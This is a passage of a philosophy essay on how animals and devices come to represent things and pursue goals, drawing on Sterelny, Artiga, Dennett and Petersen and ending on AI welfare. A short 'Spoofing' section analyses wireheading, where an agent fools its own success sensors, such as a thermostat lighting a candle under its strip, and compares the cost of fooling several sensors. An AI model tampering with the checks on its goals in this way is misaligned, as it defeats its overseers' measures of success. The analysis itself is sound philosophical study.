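Adams and Maher also think that a system can represent something in its own right only if it can correct itself. They start from Haugeland's distinction between original and derivative intentionality (being about something). A secret signal between two people has derivative intentionality, because it is about something only through their agreement on what it would mean. Some things must have original intentionality, and a theory of perception should explain how perceptual states have it.

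Adams and Maher make a parallel distinction about norms. If Nat says that a window should be shut, the open window falls short of a norm, but somebody else has to shut it. If Nat tells himself to shut his mouth, he can change his own behaviour to meet the norm. They require a representing system, like Nat, to be able to change its own behaviour in response to its inaccuracies, though it needn't notice or correct every one.

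Adams and Maher argue that constancy mechanisms lack this ability, citing under-constancy as evidence. Even a healthy mechanism often errs predictably, producing a size estimate between the object's real size and the size of its image. The mechanism can do nothing about this error by itself, though they accept that it might be part of a larger system that can.

Under-constancy alone is only a small problem for Schulte's theory. Suppose a toad's cells respond in the same way to a nearby object 1 cm high and a more distant one 1.2 cm high. The condition common to every case is then that an object between 1 and 1.2 cm high is present. This content is vaguer than "1 cm high", but it is still about something in front of the toad.

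The requirement of self-correction is harder to answer. Toads seem to change their behaviour when it achieves nothing. Ewert reports that a toad that repeatedly sees the same worm-like dummy eventually stops trying to catch it, but may respond fully to a dummy of the same size with different markings. However, Ewert classes this as habituation, a kind of learning that comes from repetition alone. The toad may be losing interest in the dummy without registering that it was wrong about it.

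A constancy theorist can instead ask what responding to a failure involves. If the animal must recognise the failure as a mistake, it needs another state that is about the mistake. That state would have to be correctable too, which leads to an infinite regress. If failures only need to have some effect that improves later behaviour, simple feedback is enough, and many animals and some machines could qualify. Adams and Maher don't want to require an animal to think about the accuracy of its own perceptions, so they would presumably prefer the weaker requirement. They and Schulte would then disagree mainly about which animals meet it.

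Their own example is the vervet monkey, which gives different alarm calls for different predators. Some evidence, which other researchers have questioned, suggests that adults punish infants for wrong calls and reward them for right ones. If so, the troop can correct its members' mistakes. An infant that depended entirely on the adults would still be rather like Nat's window, so perhaps the troop meets the requirement, or perhaps the infant does once it can learn from the punishment.

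The requirement also makes more than one channel necessary again. A frog whose eyes are too high can't discover its mistake from the image alone, because the same image leads to the same short snap. It would need another signal, such as the feel of its tongue closing on nothing, and a way for that signal to change its next attempt. But a frog that never adjusted its aim would still miss the prey, and Schulte can say that it was wrong about the distance even if it could never find out.

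## Animals that follow one cue and animals that follow many

When a frog's tongue catches nothing, the frog receives a second signal about its prey, whether or not it uses that signal. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has tried to explain when animals benefit from using several signals together, most fully in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). He also thinks that an animal with only one signal to use does not represent the thing that normally produces that signal.

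### Detection and robust tracking

Sterelny calls the simplest arrangement a detection system, in which one specific signal sets off one specific response. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, repeats Sterelny's example of the cockroach, which runs away when its hair cells register a gust of air. The gust may come from a striking toad, in which case running from it takes the cockroach away from the toad. A mechanism like this takes few resources to build and run.

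In robust tracking, an animal's response depends on several cues taken together. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of reed warblers, and a warbler decides whether to throw an egg out based on the egg's size, colour and shape, when the egg appeared, and whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest. The warbler still uses these cues for only one kind of response. Sterelny calls the ability to respond in different ways to the same information "response breadth", as when an animal that has noticed a predator may flee, approach it or just stay alert. An internal state that combines robust tracking with response breadth is a "decoupled representation", which Sterelny considers similar to a belief.

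Whether an animal does better following one cue or many depends on its environment. In a transparent environment, a simple cue reliably accompanies whatever matters to the animal. In a translucent one, things that matter in the same way can look different, and things that matter in different ways can look alike. Sterelny calls an environment hostile when other living things cause this confusion. For example, some fireflies find mates by approaching a particular sequence of flashes, which predators imitate to lure them.

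Deception has a different effect from ordinary noise because deceivers evolve too. If copying the flashes gets predators food, more predators will copy them, and the flashes will become worse evidence of a mate. An animal that also checks a second cue can be fooled only by a predator that copies both. Sterelny (2001) argues in *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays* that competition and predation were the main reason some lineages went from detecting conditions to representing them. He complains that philosophers who think animals can manage without inner models of the world have mostly chosen examples involving inanimate things. The eggs of some host birds show how far such a contest can go. According to the University of Cambridge, Claire Spottiswoode, who has run field experiments in Africa, compares these eggs to banknotes, with markings so varied and complex that they may be very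 hard to forge.

The benefits of better discrimination have to outweigh its drawbacks, and whether they do depends partly on how common the danger is. Autzen (2017), in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, compares two predator detectors. The first misses 10% of predators and gives a false alarm on 5% of safe occasions, while the second misses 5% and gives a false alarm on 10%. A correct response is worth 1 unit of fitness, a false alarm 0.5 and a missed predator 0.1. If a predator is present half the time, the second detector does better, averaging 0.953 against 0.943. If a predator is present 1% of the time, the first does better, averaging 0.974 against 0.950, even though missing a predator is as harmful as before. Autzen uses this to correct Sterelny, who had written as if only the harm done by each kind of error mattered. Cuckoo hosts seem to fit the correction. *Cuckoos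 and cowbirds versus hosts* reports that hosts do better to accept every egg when cuckoos are rare enough, and that their defences vary with the local risk. So a hostile environment favours robust tracking only if the danger is frequent or harmful enough.

### The ants that carried off the living

Sterelny's standard example of an animal following one cue is the ant, which carries dead nestmates to a refuse pile. Wilson, Durlach and Roth (1958), in *Chemical Releasers of Necrophoric Behavior in Ants*, looked for the stimulus that triggers this behavior. They daubed a 6 mm square of filter paper with an extract of dead harvester ants and put it 5 cm from a nest entrance, along with five untreated squares. In each of three trials, the first workers to find the treated square picked it up within five minutes and took it to the refuse pile. During the first day, the ants carried only one untreated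 square in that direction.

The ants also carried seeds daubed with the extract to the refuse pile, though they would normally have stored or ignored them. On three occasions the experimenters daubed live workers. Nestmates carried these workers to the pile, and each time the workers walked home they were carried out again. This went on for one to two hours on each occasion.

The experimenters also soaked three corpses in acetone for one to three weeks to remove the chemicals. Workers licked and chewed these corpses instead of immediately carrying them off. When the experimenters daubed one with the extract, the workers that had been licking it took it to the refuse pile. Of the pure chemicals they tried on paper, only oleic acid, a fatty acid, produced this behaviour.

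The story has changed a little in the retelling. *Flexible Content* (2005), which discusses an earlier essay by Sterelny, describes ants carrying off a live nestmate that smells of oleic acid, "despite its lively struggles". In the 1958 experiment, the live ants were daubed with the full corpse extract, and they folded up their legs when carried, as workers usually do when nestmates carry them to a new nest site. The carriers therefore had less evidence that the ants were alive than in the retold version, although the daubed ants had been walking about.

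Sterelny concludes that the ants react to a chemical and have no representation of corpses or death. *Flexible Content* adds a similar argument by Colin Allen and Marc Hauser, who say that an animal with a concept of death must distinguish death from the evidence for it. They would expect such an animal to give less weight to a cue that had recently misled it. The repeated trips to the refuse pile suggest that the ants didn't discount the cue, but this evidence is weak because different workers may have done the carrying each time.

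Even this example may not be a pure case of following one cue. Artiga, in *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, cites work by Dong-Hwan Choe and colleagues on Argentine ants. The chemicals that trigger corpse-carrying in that species are present on living ants too, but living ants also have "chemical vital signs" that inhibit the response, so it depends on one set of chemicals being present and another being absent. The effect of oleic acid also varies. Deborah Gordon reported in 1983 that ants sometimes took objects treated with it into the nest, especially when many workers were out foraging. Spurrett doubts that anyone has found an animal with a detection system in the strict sense, but still thinks the idea is a useful idealisation.

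### Three tests

Experimenters can tell the two kinds of mechanism apart in three ways:

1. **Remove a cue.** An animal that depends on that cue stops responding. An animal with others may carry on.
2. **Substitute a cue.** The experimenter supplies the cue without the thing it normally comes from. An animal that uses only that cue responds as usual, while one that checks others may not.
3. **Set cues in conflict.** The experimenter makes two cues indicate different things. The response shows which cue the animal follows, or whether it settles on something in between.

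Wilson and colleagues used the first test when they soaked the corpses, and the ants failed to recognise them. They used the second when they put the smell on paper and seeds, which the ants accepted as corpses.

William Keeton glued magnets to the backs of experienced homing pigeons to interfere with one of their cues, then released them 27 to 50 km from home. *Magnets Interfere with Pigeon Homing* (1971) reports that the magnets often disoriented the birds under total overcast, but not in similar releases under clear skies.

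Together, the releases under clear skies and under cloud suggest that an experienced pigeon can find its direction from either the sun or the earth's magnetic field, so losing one does little harm. The clear-sky releases alone would suggest that pigeons don't use the field, and the cloudy releases alone would suggest that they can't do without it. An experimenter can therefore miss an animal's use of one channel when a second is available. *A magnet attached to the forehead disrupts magnetic compass orientation*, a later study of a migratory songbird, describes the earlier research with magnets as rather inconsistent. Birds that could see the sun or use other cues tended to show no effect, which leaves open whether they normally use the magnetic field.

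### Judging size by eye and hand

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks used the third test on people in 2002. Their participants judged which of two objects was taller, by sight, by touch or by both. They could detect finer differences with both senses than with the better sense alone (Kristiansen, Scheller and colleagues, 2025, *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*). Averaging two independent estimates cancels some of the random error in each.

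A plain average is not the best way of doing this if one sense is more precise. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* gives the rule that minimises the error, in which each sense gets a weight proportional to the inverse of its error variance (the average squared size of its random errors):

weight of eye = (1/variance of eye) / (1/variance of eye + 1/variance of hand)

Suppose the eye's estimates have an error variance of 1 and the hand's have a variance of 4. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives the eye a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and the hand a weight of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The variance of a weighted average of independent estimates is the sum of each variance times the square of its weight, which here is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8. This is lower than the eye's variance alone, even though the hand is much less precise than the eye.

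Now make the object look 45 mm high and feel 50 mm high. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* uses these sizes and weights to show what a combined estimate would be. Two other rules that people might follow give different results:

| Rule | Height judged | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the more precise sense | 45 mm | 1 |
| Average the two equally | 47.5 mm | 1.25 |
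| Weight by inverse variance | 46 mm | 0.8 |

The equal average has a larger error than the eye alone. An experimenter can measure the precision of each sense separately and work out what the third rule predicts for the two together. *Temporal representation impairment in developmental dyslexia for unisensory and multisensory stimuli* describes Ernst and Banks's results as consistent with this rule. Researchers have to measure carefully to see the benefit, because the finest difference a person can detect depends on the square root of the variance. Combining the senses shrinks that difference by only about 11% in this example, and by at most about 29%, when both senses are equally precise.

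The same rule can apply within one sense. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, had people judge the size of a disk held edge-on between thumb and index finger. One cue is the distance between the fingers, and the other is how the disk's edge dents the skin, since a small disk curves more sharply than a large one. Allen and Goldreich compared the three rules in the table and found that people combined the cues optimally.

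The rule assumes that the two senses make independent errors. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the best weights would be 1 for the eye and 0 for the hand, so the hand would add nothing. Keeping the old weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give a variance of 1.12, which is worse than using the eye alone. As with the three voting sensors, the value of another channel depends on how independent its errors are from those of the other channels.

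People who follow the rule must be sensitive to how precise each sense is, but they don't need an internal state that represents this precision. In *Bayesian Cue Integration as a Developmental Outcome of Reward Mediated Learning*, a simulated learner received noisy sights and sounds from a common source and learned from rewards where to turn. After 100,000 training steps, its errors closely matched those of the optimal rule.

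### Separate reflexes

An animal can cope with losing a cue without having any internal state that combines its cues. A kangaroo rat with separate connections from sight to jumping and from hearing to jumping would cope with deafness as well as Dretske's rat, so removing a cue wouldn't distinguish the two. Engineers have also built robots from separate reflexes.

Ants seem to find their way home with a repertoire of routines instead of a map, as Cheng describes in *How to navigate without maps*. One of these routines, path integration, continuously tracks the straight-line distance and direction from the starting point, and the ant can use it at any time. An ant that loses sight of a landmark may therefore still head home without any state that represents the nest's position and draws on both landmarks and path integration.

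Ants, which seem easily fooled about corpses, can be fairly discriminating about their nests. Huber and Knaden (2017) found in *Homing Ants Get Confused When Nest Cues Are Also Route Cues* that desert ants search less accurately for the nest if the cues that mark it also appear along the route. If only part of a nest cue appears along the route, the ants rely on the other part. An ant could do this by learning about each cue separately, although it looks like the flexibility about evidence that Allen and Hauser wanted. The result also suggests that Sterelny's distinction applies to particular mechanisms and not to whole animals.

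Conflicting cues provide stronger evidence of a shared state. If one reflex overrode the other, people would judge an object that looks 45 mm high and feels 50 mm high to be one of those heights, not 46 mm. But two reflexes can also produce a compromise if they pull on the same muscles, so the evidence depends on Ernst and Banks's participants comparing heights and not just reaching. It also depends on how complete the compromise is. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* distinguishes full fusion from partial integration. In full fusion, the felt height drops by 4 mm and the seen height rises by 1 mm, leaving one estimate. In partial integration, they might shift by only 2 mm and 0.5 mm, leaving two estimates, each influenced by the other.

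An animal that responds to an object in several ways doesn't necessarily use one shared state for all of them either. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, describes an animal that shelters under a tree when it is hot and climbs the same tree when it is hungry. It might be responding to the shadow in one case and the fruit in the other, with no state that is about the tree. Frogs seem to work rather like this. They use different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and escape threats, and damage to the visual system can affect one of these abilities without the others.

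Papineau would instead look for a single state that leads to different actions when the animal wants different things, as when a rat that hears a bell presses a lever if it is hungry and pulls a chain if it is thirsty. One could extend this idea to several cues by teaching a kangaroo rat to press a lever whenever it sees a snake, then letting it hear a rattle for the first time since the training. If it presses the lever, the sight and the sound probably lead to something in common. But the rattle might work by reviving the visual state, so recording from the rat's brain would also help.

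### The cricket's bat detector

Artiga denies that an animal needs several cues to represent something. He argues that many detectors are representations in the full sense. A detector, as he uses the term, is a mechanism that is triggered by a specific stimulus, has a specific effect, and is usually largely innate. Some philosophers already accept detectors as representations, but only as a limiting case, "in the way zero is a number", as Millikan puts it. Artiga thinks that treating them as a limiting case concedes too much.

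His main example is a field cricket that bats hunt at night. The cricket's eardrums are on its front legs, and each connects to 60 to 70 receptor cells, about a quarter of which respond best to high frequencies, including the ultrasound of bats. These cells excite a neuron called AN2, which has no other source of information about the bat. When AN2 fires, the cricket steers away, and researchers have described this firing as both necessary and sufficient for the response.

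Artiga argues that AN2 has three marks of a representation: its content helps explain behaviour, attributing this content to it guides research, and the content can be false. Sterelny could respond to each of them.

On the first mark, Artiga borrows Dretske's explanation of why an internal state causes a particular movement. AN2 came to trigger steering because, in the evolutionary past, its firing indicated bats. Dretske allowed such explanations only for learned behaviour. He pointed out that if a moth's bat signal suddenly came to indicate a willing mate, the moth would still flee. Artiga seems right to reply that a moth that had learned to flee would do the same until it had time to learn otherwise, so the example doesn't separate learning from natural selection.

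Sterelny has a different reason for doubting the explanation. He distinguishes explanations that describe the actual sequence of events from explanations that show what would have happened anyway. New Zealand's birth rate fell after the First World War, and one could in principle explain this by describing every couple's decisions. But if people had fewer children because they were moving to towns, the rate would have fallen even had individual couples decided differently. Sterelny thinks representations belong in explanations that show what would have happened anyway.

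A cricket would steer away if a loudspeaker played ultrasound with no bat present, but not if a bat approached in silence. Ultrasound is common to all the situations in which it would steer away, so the bat seems unnecessary to the explanation. A reed warbler is different, because the occasions on which it throws out an egg need not share any single cue. *Flexible Content* quotes a similar suggestion by Jonathan Bennett. If an animal gives the same warning cry in response to very different stimuli, and all they share is that each is evidence of a predator, this is a reason to say that the animal thinks a predator is near. No single stimulus could then explain the cry, though a list of stimuli still might.

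Artiga's best answer concerns behaviour that fails, such as male clothes moths flying into traps baited with the scent of females. No female is there to cause this, and he thinks that saying moths are built to be attracted to the scent explains very little. Sterelny could add that the scent led the moths' ancestors to females, which would explain the mechanism without mentioning content. Artiga responds that, according to teleosemantics, for a state to have content is just for it to have this kind of history and function. This is consistent, but it weakens his case because he set out to rely on teleosemantics as little as possible.

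The second mark is less persuasive. When researchers asked which part of AN2's activity carries the message, they found that bursts of firing, not isolated spikes, reliably signal the location of the stimulus and predict the cricket's response. But they could have asked the same question about a neuron that represents ultrasound, or even about one that merely filters it. Artiga also argues that a content such as "dead nestmate" lets biologists group ant species that respond to different chemicals and dispose of corpses in different ways, such as scattering them around the nest or burying them. But Sterelny could group these species by the function of getting rid of corpses, and Artiga accepts in a note that this behaviour also unites them.

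On the third mark, Artiga says that AN2's firing is false when no bat is nearby. If the cricket had no other cues to use, it would fail Adams and Maher's requirement of self-correction. *Situated Neural Representations* gives an example of an animal that does have other cues. The animal takes something in the dark for a cow, gets closer, and switches to a representation of a horse, which better fits what it now sees and hears. But Artiga sees nothing in the idea of error that requires the ability to self-correct, and Sterelny would have to explain why error should require it.

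### Representing something, and representing the bat

Even if AN2 represents something, it may not represent bats, as Artiga acknowledges in a note. He points out that the neuron could misrepresent even if it represented ultrasound, for instance when a neuroscientist makes it fire with an electrode. He also allows that a fuller account of the cricket's hearing might favour ultrasound as the content. His three marks therefore support the claim that the neuron is a representation much better than they support any claim about whether it represents the ultrasound or the more distant bat.

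*Flexible Content* asks why an ant that can't represent death shouldn't at least represent oleic acid. It answers that a representation would add nothing to the explanation of the ant's behaviour, and that the stimulus controls that behaviour too rigidly. These may be good reasons, but they are separate from the claim that one cue can't fix a distal content. Sterelny's later theory may also leave more room for simple representations, since *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition* (Christensen, 2009) describes it as a series of increasingly complex grades of representation, beginning with simple detection.

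Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* uses Millikan's argument about frogs and food to assign distal content to the neurons that guide dragonflies to their prey. By the same reasoning, AN2's firing is about the bat, because it leads to a useful change of course only if there is a bat to avoid.

If this argument works, neither representation nor distal content requires several cues. Someone who rejects it could still agree that AN2 is a representation but require a second channel before calling it a representation of bats. If the gust from a bat's wings also made a cricket's AN2 fire, ultrasound would no longer accompany every response, and Sterelny would have a reason to include the bat in the explanation. For Artiga, AN2 represents bats even without the gust, which would only make this easier to show.

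## Dennett's thermostat and goals pursued by several means

Sterelny and Artiga disagree about how much an animal needs before it represents a bat or a corpse, but both expect some arrangements to qualify and others to fail. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, denies that there is a line between arrangements that represent and those that don't. He imagines adding connections to a thermostat. Each one makes it more definite what the device's states are about, though never completely definite.

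Dennett's argument relies on what he calls the intentional stance, a way of predicting behaviour. We treat a thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. For Dennett, having beliefs is just being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity. A thermostat barely qualifies, and a lectern doesn't. We could credit the lectern with a desire to stay where it is, but we already knew it would stay there, so doing this adds nothing to our predictions.

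### Fewer and fewer other jobs

Dennett thinks we credit a plain thermostat with too much if we say it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Its insides support only something like "A is too F, and doing K makes A less F". An engineer can connect the same control box to a float and a valve to keep a tank full, or to a speedometer and a throttle to keep a train at a steady speed.

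Dennett then adds other ways of learning about the temperature. The device gets an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. It also gets some knowledge of geography, so it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. Next he gives it more to do. It chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the draught seals.

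Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else. To make it control the water level in a tank, an engineer would now have to find something that accompanies low water as shivering accompanies cold, and something that keeps water in as a draught seal keeps heat in. Dennett also explains this using the logician's notion of a model, which here is a way of matching the device's internal states to things in the world so that everything it does makes sense. As the connections multiply, fewer models fit, until a single interpretation is "practically (but never in principle) dictated".

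Dennett credits John McCarthy with a comparison to code-breaking that makes the qualification clearer. If each letter of a message stands for another letter, XYX could mean "mum", "dad" or "eye". A message of several hundred letters will almost certainly have only one sensible reading, but a second is always logically possible, however long the message is.

Extra connections also can't make the thermostat's state about this boiler rather than an exact duplicate in another house. Dennett says the state is about this boiler because the thermostat is fastened to it, and he thinks the same holds for people. Someone moved to a planet that differed from ours only in ways they couldn't detect would never notice. But a person would notice almost any larger change, whereas the plain thermostat can't tell a room from a water tank.

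Dennett describes the difference as a two-way constraint between a system and its environment. A rich system in a given state needs a very specific environment to work properly, and if someone moves it to a different environment, it changes state to suit. The magnetic bacterium, which Dennett doesn't discuss here, doesn't change state in this way, because it keeps following the magnetic field after a move south of the equator.

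### A slope where Lloyd draws a line

On Lloyd's theory, Squint represents a lamp when it has two working sensors but represents nothing when it has only one. Dennett says there is "no magic moment" at which a thermostat that gains one connection after another begins to represent its surroundings. In his view, even the simple thermostat has a minimal representation.

For Dennett, an extra sensor matters only as far as it rules out other jobs the device could do. A second metal strip beside the first would give the thermostat two channels but rule out very little, because the engineer could replace both strips with floats. The ear and the geography rule out much more, because few other things are related to one another in the way that rooms, people, cities and months are. Dennett also considers the connections of the whole system, whereas Lloyd counts the channels into one state. Aizawa's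 one-eared listener is therefore an easy case for Dennett, since that person can also look for the player, ask a neighbour or hum the tune.

Dennett's argument helps less with the distality problem. Moving the device from one job to another tests whether it suits rooms, tanks or trains, but these are all things out in the world. The rival reading, "the strip is cool, or the eye registers shivering shapes, or the ear registers certain words", fits the device wherever it is moved. To reject this reading, Dennett would have to rely on his rule that the beliefs we attribute to a system should be the truths relevant to its interests. A device whose goal is a warm room has no interest in the shapes on its own eye. This seems reasonable, but if the goal were a warm strip, the same rule would make the device's beliefs about the strip. The rule therefore makes the beliefs about the room only if the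 goal is already about the room.

### Persistence, plasticity and robust outcomes

Mid-twentieth-century biologists and philosophers tried to explain goals without assuming a mind. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes how Ernest Nagel rejected two accounts of goal-directedness. The first required an agent with a mental representation of the goal, which excludes a tadpole developing into a frog. The second, from the biologist Ernst Mayr, required an evolved programme, which Nagel thought would wrongly include the knee reflex.

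Nagel preferred to look at how a system behaves, as Gerd Sommerhoff had done. The two marks of a goal-directed system, as Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, define them, are:

- **Persistence.** The system returns to a path towards the goal after something knocks it off course.
- **Plasticity.** It finds such a path from a variety of starting points.

Nagel's example of a goal-directed process is the body keeping the water content of the blood at about 90%. A system needs only one cue to reach a goal from different starting points and to correct its course after straying. McShea's page at Duke University gives the example of a homing torpedo, which follows the sound of its target ship wherever it starts and however far it strays.

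A marble in a bowl also has both marks, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and rolls back after a push. Nagel added a condition to exclude it, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Babcock and McShea include it as minimally goal-directed, much as Dennett includes the thermostat. According to *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), Francis Heylighen treats a goal as an attractor, a state that a system tends to return to after a disturbance. He excludes the ball in the bowl by counting only systems that are far from equilibrium, which need a continual supply of energy to stay as they are.

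Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives an exact definition of the robustness that his theory requires. An outcome F is a robust outcome function of a system S if and only if:

1. S produces F in response to a range of different inputs.
2. S produces F in a range of different relevant external conditions.

Shea's main example is reaching for an object. If experimenters secretly move the target while a person's eyes are jumping towards it, the hand still gets there. People wearing goggles that shift everything 15 degrees to the left miss by nearly that much at first, but hit the target again after a series of attempts. A ball that shook itself at random would also reach the bottom of a rough crater from many positions, but Shea excludes it because no input affects whether or how it shakes.

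Shea considers whether goal-directedness should also require different means, as Denis Walsh holds, and decides that it should not. A plant may get a seed into a gap in the forest by scattering seeds in all directions. This one method works wherever the gap is, and several cues about the season may control when the plant uses it. Shea also points out that an outcome can be robust without any representation. For example, several backup mechanisms ensure that an animal's sexual traits develop together. Having several means is therefore a further feature of some goal-directed systems, and using it to settle what a goal is about requires a separate argument.

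### From several means to one goal

Dretske's argument from two routes can also be applied in reverse to behaviour. Suppose a squirrel gets nuts from a feeder by crawling along a branch, and climbs the pole if someone cuts the branch off. Its goal is then to get the nuts, not to crawl along the branch, because all its successful attempts end with the nuts and only some of them use the branch.

Dennett makes a similar point about a stockbroker ordering 500 shares in General Motors. Countless different finger movements and sounds would have placed the same order, and someone who predicted the exact movements without seeing this would miss a real pattern. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Dennett would agree that we choose whether to look for goals, but he holds that how well we then predict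 behaviour is an objective fact.

The reversed argument still allows the goal to be a list of means, "branch or pole", just as the original allowed what is represented to be a list of stimuli. It also has trouble distinguishing the nuts from later outcomes as the goal. Whichever way the squirrel gets the nuts, it then eats, survives and perhaps breeds, so all the routes share those outcomes too. Okasha suspects that picking out "the" goal in such a chain is partly a matter of convention.

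Experiments can sometimes narrow down which goal an organism is pursuing. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Tests with artificial light could show that the plankton are keeping the light around them roughly constant. But the behaviour probably evolved because of a benefit associated with the light level, such as avoiding predators. So the goal that the tests reveal can differ from the behaviour's function.

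The enriched thermostat shows a more basic limit on what several means can do. Suppose it can warm the room by running the boiler or, on a mild day, by sealing the windows. The table now includes sealing the windows, which nobody would call heating the room.

| Action | Boiler on | Room warm | Strip warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the boiler | yes | yes | yes |
| Seal the windows | no | yes | yes |
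| Hold a candle under the strip | no | no | yes |

A second way to heat the room rules out "boiler on" as the device's goal. It doesn't rule out keeping the temperature-sensing strip warm, because anything that warms the room also warms the strip. Adding a third or fourth way wouldn't help. To tell whether the goal is a warm room or a warm strip, we would have to offer the device something that warms only the strip, such as a candle held near it, and see whether the device used it.

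Having several means to a goal is only partly like having several sensors. It rules out the goal being one particular action, but the goal could still be a certain reading on the system's own sensor. A second sensor helps more with this problem, because a candle under the strip changes the strip's reading while the eye still detects people shivering.

### Spoofing

Spoofing a goal means satisfying whatever registers success without achieving the goal. A decoy that sounds like a ship would do this to the torpedo. An agent can also do it to itself, and people call this wireheading, after the idea of an animal that stimulates the reward centres of its own brain through a wire. The thermostat would do it by lighting the candle. A more versatile device may be more likely to do this, since one that can buy fuel might also be able to buy candles.

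Extra sensors can make warming the room easier than fooling the thermostat. Suppose warming the room takes 5 units of effort and fooling any one sensor takes 2. With one sensor, fooling it is easier than warming the room. With three sensors that all have to register warmth, fooling them takes 6, so warming the room is easier. If only a majority has to register warmth, fooling two sensors takes 4, so fooling the thermostat is easier again.

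This assumes that someone has to fool each sensor separately. If all three feed one internal state that means "warm enough", anyone who can change that state for 2 units can ignore the sensors, however many there are. This is awkward for Dretske and Lloyd, because the state where their channels converge is also the easiest place to spoof the goal.

### Goals made of other goals

A goal that isn't located in any one place might avoid this problem. Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, proposed a similar idea in a 2025 talk at the University of Hong Kong, *Desire homuncularism*. According to the abstract, complex desires about the world have to be built out of simpler desires belonging to the system's parts. (A homunculus, or "little man", is a part of a mind that does a simpler mind-like job.) Petersen credits the idea to Dennett's 2017 suggestion that genuine minds need parts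 with simpler forms of caring, and to work by Terrence Deacon that inspired it.

Petersen contrasts a stereotypical company, which still aims to maximise profit after replacing an employee, with a volunteer club, whose aims shift when a member joins or leaves. The club's aims shift because they come from the Pareto frontier of its members' motives, the set of options that can't be improved on for one member without making things worse for another.

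Suppose a walking club has two members, Ann and Ben, who rate four outings out of ten:

| Outing | Ann | Ben | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain | 9 | 2 | yes |
| River path | 6 | 6 | yes |
| Old town | 2 | 9 | yes |
| Ring road | 1 | 1 | no |

If Ben leaves, only the mountain remains on the frontier. Petersen takes such a change as a sign that the club is more deeply integrated than the company, since the members' goals make up the club's goal rather than merely serving it.

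He also claims that goals like the club's are more firmly about the world, and compares them to Dennett's thermostat, whose extra sensors made its belief-like states more definite. Many different states of the world could satisfy a company's profit motive, and someone might spoof it by changing numbers in a spreadsheet. Someone trying to spoof the club would have to fool each member about something different.

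Although the club's goal may be hard to fake, the frontier still leaves it fairly vague. The frontier excludes the ring road but leaves three outings, and the members need some further way to choose among them.

The company example also mixes up the number of goals with the number of checks. A real company has one profit motive, but its auditors, its bank and the tax office all look at the figures, so a false spreadsheet may not work for long. This looks like redundancy of sensors, which doesn't require parts with their own goals. Petersen could reply that auditors are useful because their goals differ from the managers' goals. An auditor who cared only about the company's reported profit might help falsify it. This seems to be the best argument for his proposal. Extra sensors don't stop an agent from tampering with them, but a club member who wants a real walk will object to a fake one.

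Even so, the protection depends on the members getting their information separately. If they all judge the state of the footpaths from the secretary's newsletter, one false newsletter will fool them all, a common-cause failure that separate motives don't prevent.

A chain of parts made of smaller parts also has to end somewhere. Petersen ends it with Deacon's account of the simplest purposes, in which two processes that would each exhaust themselves if left alone interfere with each other in a way that makes both last longer. At this level there may be nothing to spoof, because no sensor registers whether the processes are still going.

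### From caring to moral standing

Petersen thinks a system that really cares about something plausibly has interests and "a proto-welfare", a rudimentary way of faring well or badly. If so, it may have some moral standing. He adds that people tend to attribute minds and moral status to the same things, and that real caring could explain both. Teleosemantics needs purposes richer than those of a hammer or thermostat, and caring might supply them.

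He applies this to AI with some hesitation. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, has a complex model of the game, but he calls its goal of winning "referentially thin", like a plain thermostat's. Large language models may be similar. But nothing in his proposal prevents a machine from having the right structure. McShea's *Machine wanting* (2013) reaches a similar position with a different argument. The paper claims that wants are physical things and that logic alone cannot produce one, so a machine that only did logic would never want anything. An ordinary computer might still simulate the physical structure of wanting, although new hardware may be necessary.

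Firm reference may not be enough to give a system interests. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) ties welfare to morally significant interests and the capacity to be benefited or harmed. If an engineer gave Dennett's thermostat ten tamper-proof sensors, its goal would be firmly about the warmth of one particular room. But if that room stayed cold, it is hard to see how that would be bad for the thermostat.

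Some interests also lack firm reference. A local anaesthetic can stop an animal from protecting an injured foot, so the goal of avoiding injury is easy to spoof. That doesn't make the animal's pain matter any less when there is no anaesthetic.

Petersen can answer that the thermostat fails his test because its parts don't care about anything. But then the caring parts account for the interests, and the difficulty of spoofing the goal gives no separate reason to believe that interests exist. He would need to show that the parts care in the way that matters morally.

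Deacon's simplest case suggests how he might try. *A Matter of Time* (2026) contrasts a machine, whose goal a designer usually sets, with an autonomous system that generates its own most basic goal, to keep existing. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, likewise base the norms that make error possible on self-maintenance. A failure can then be bad for the system and not only for its owner. A bacterium that swims into poison dies, while a thermostat in a cold room carries on as before. The difference is real, but it would give every bacterium interests of a sort, and most people would want something more before calling those interests morally significant.

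Feeling is the obvious candidate for what a goal-pursuing system might lack. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers distinguishes goal states from affective desires, which he connects with pleasure and displeasure. If he is right, a system could pursue a goal by many means, and register it through many sensors, without feeling pleasure or displeasure. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare requires feeling. The programme for HKU's *AI Welfare* (2025), a symposium on a forthcoming book, lists agency alongside consciousness and sentience as possible grounds of welfare. Someone who accepts agency as a ground could accept much of Petersen's inference.

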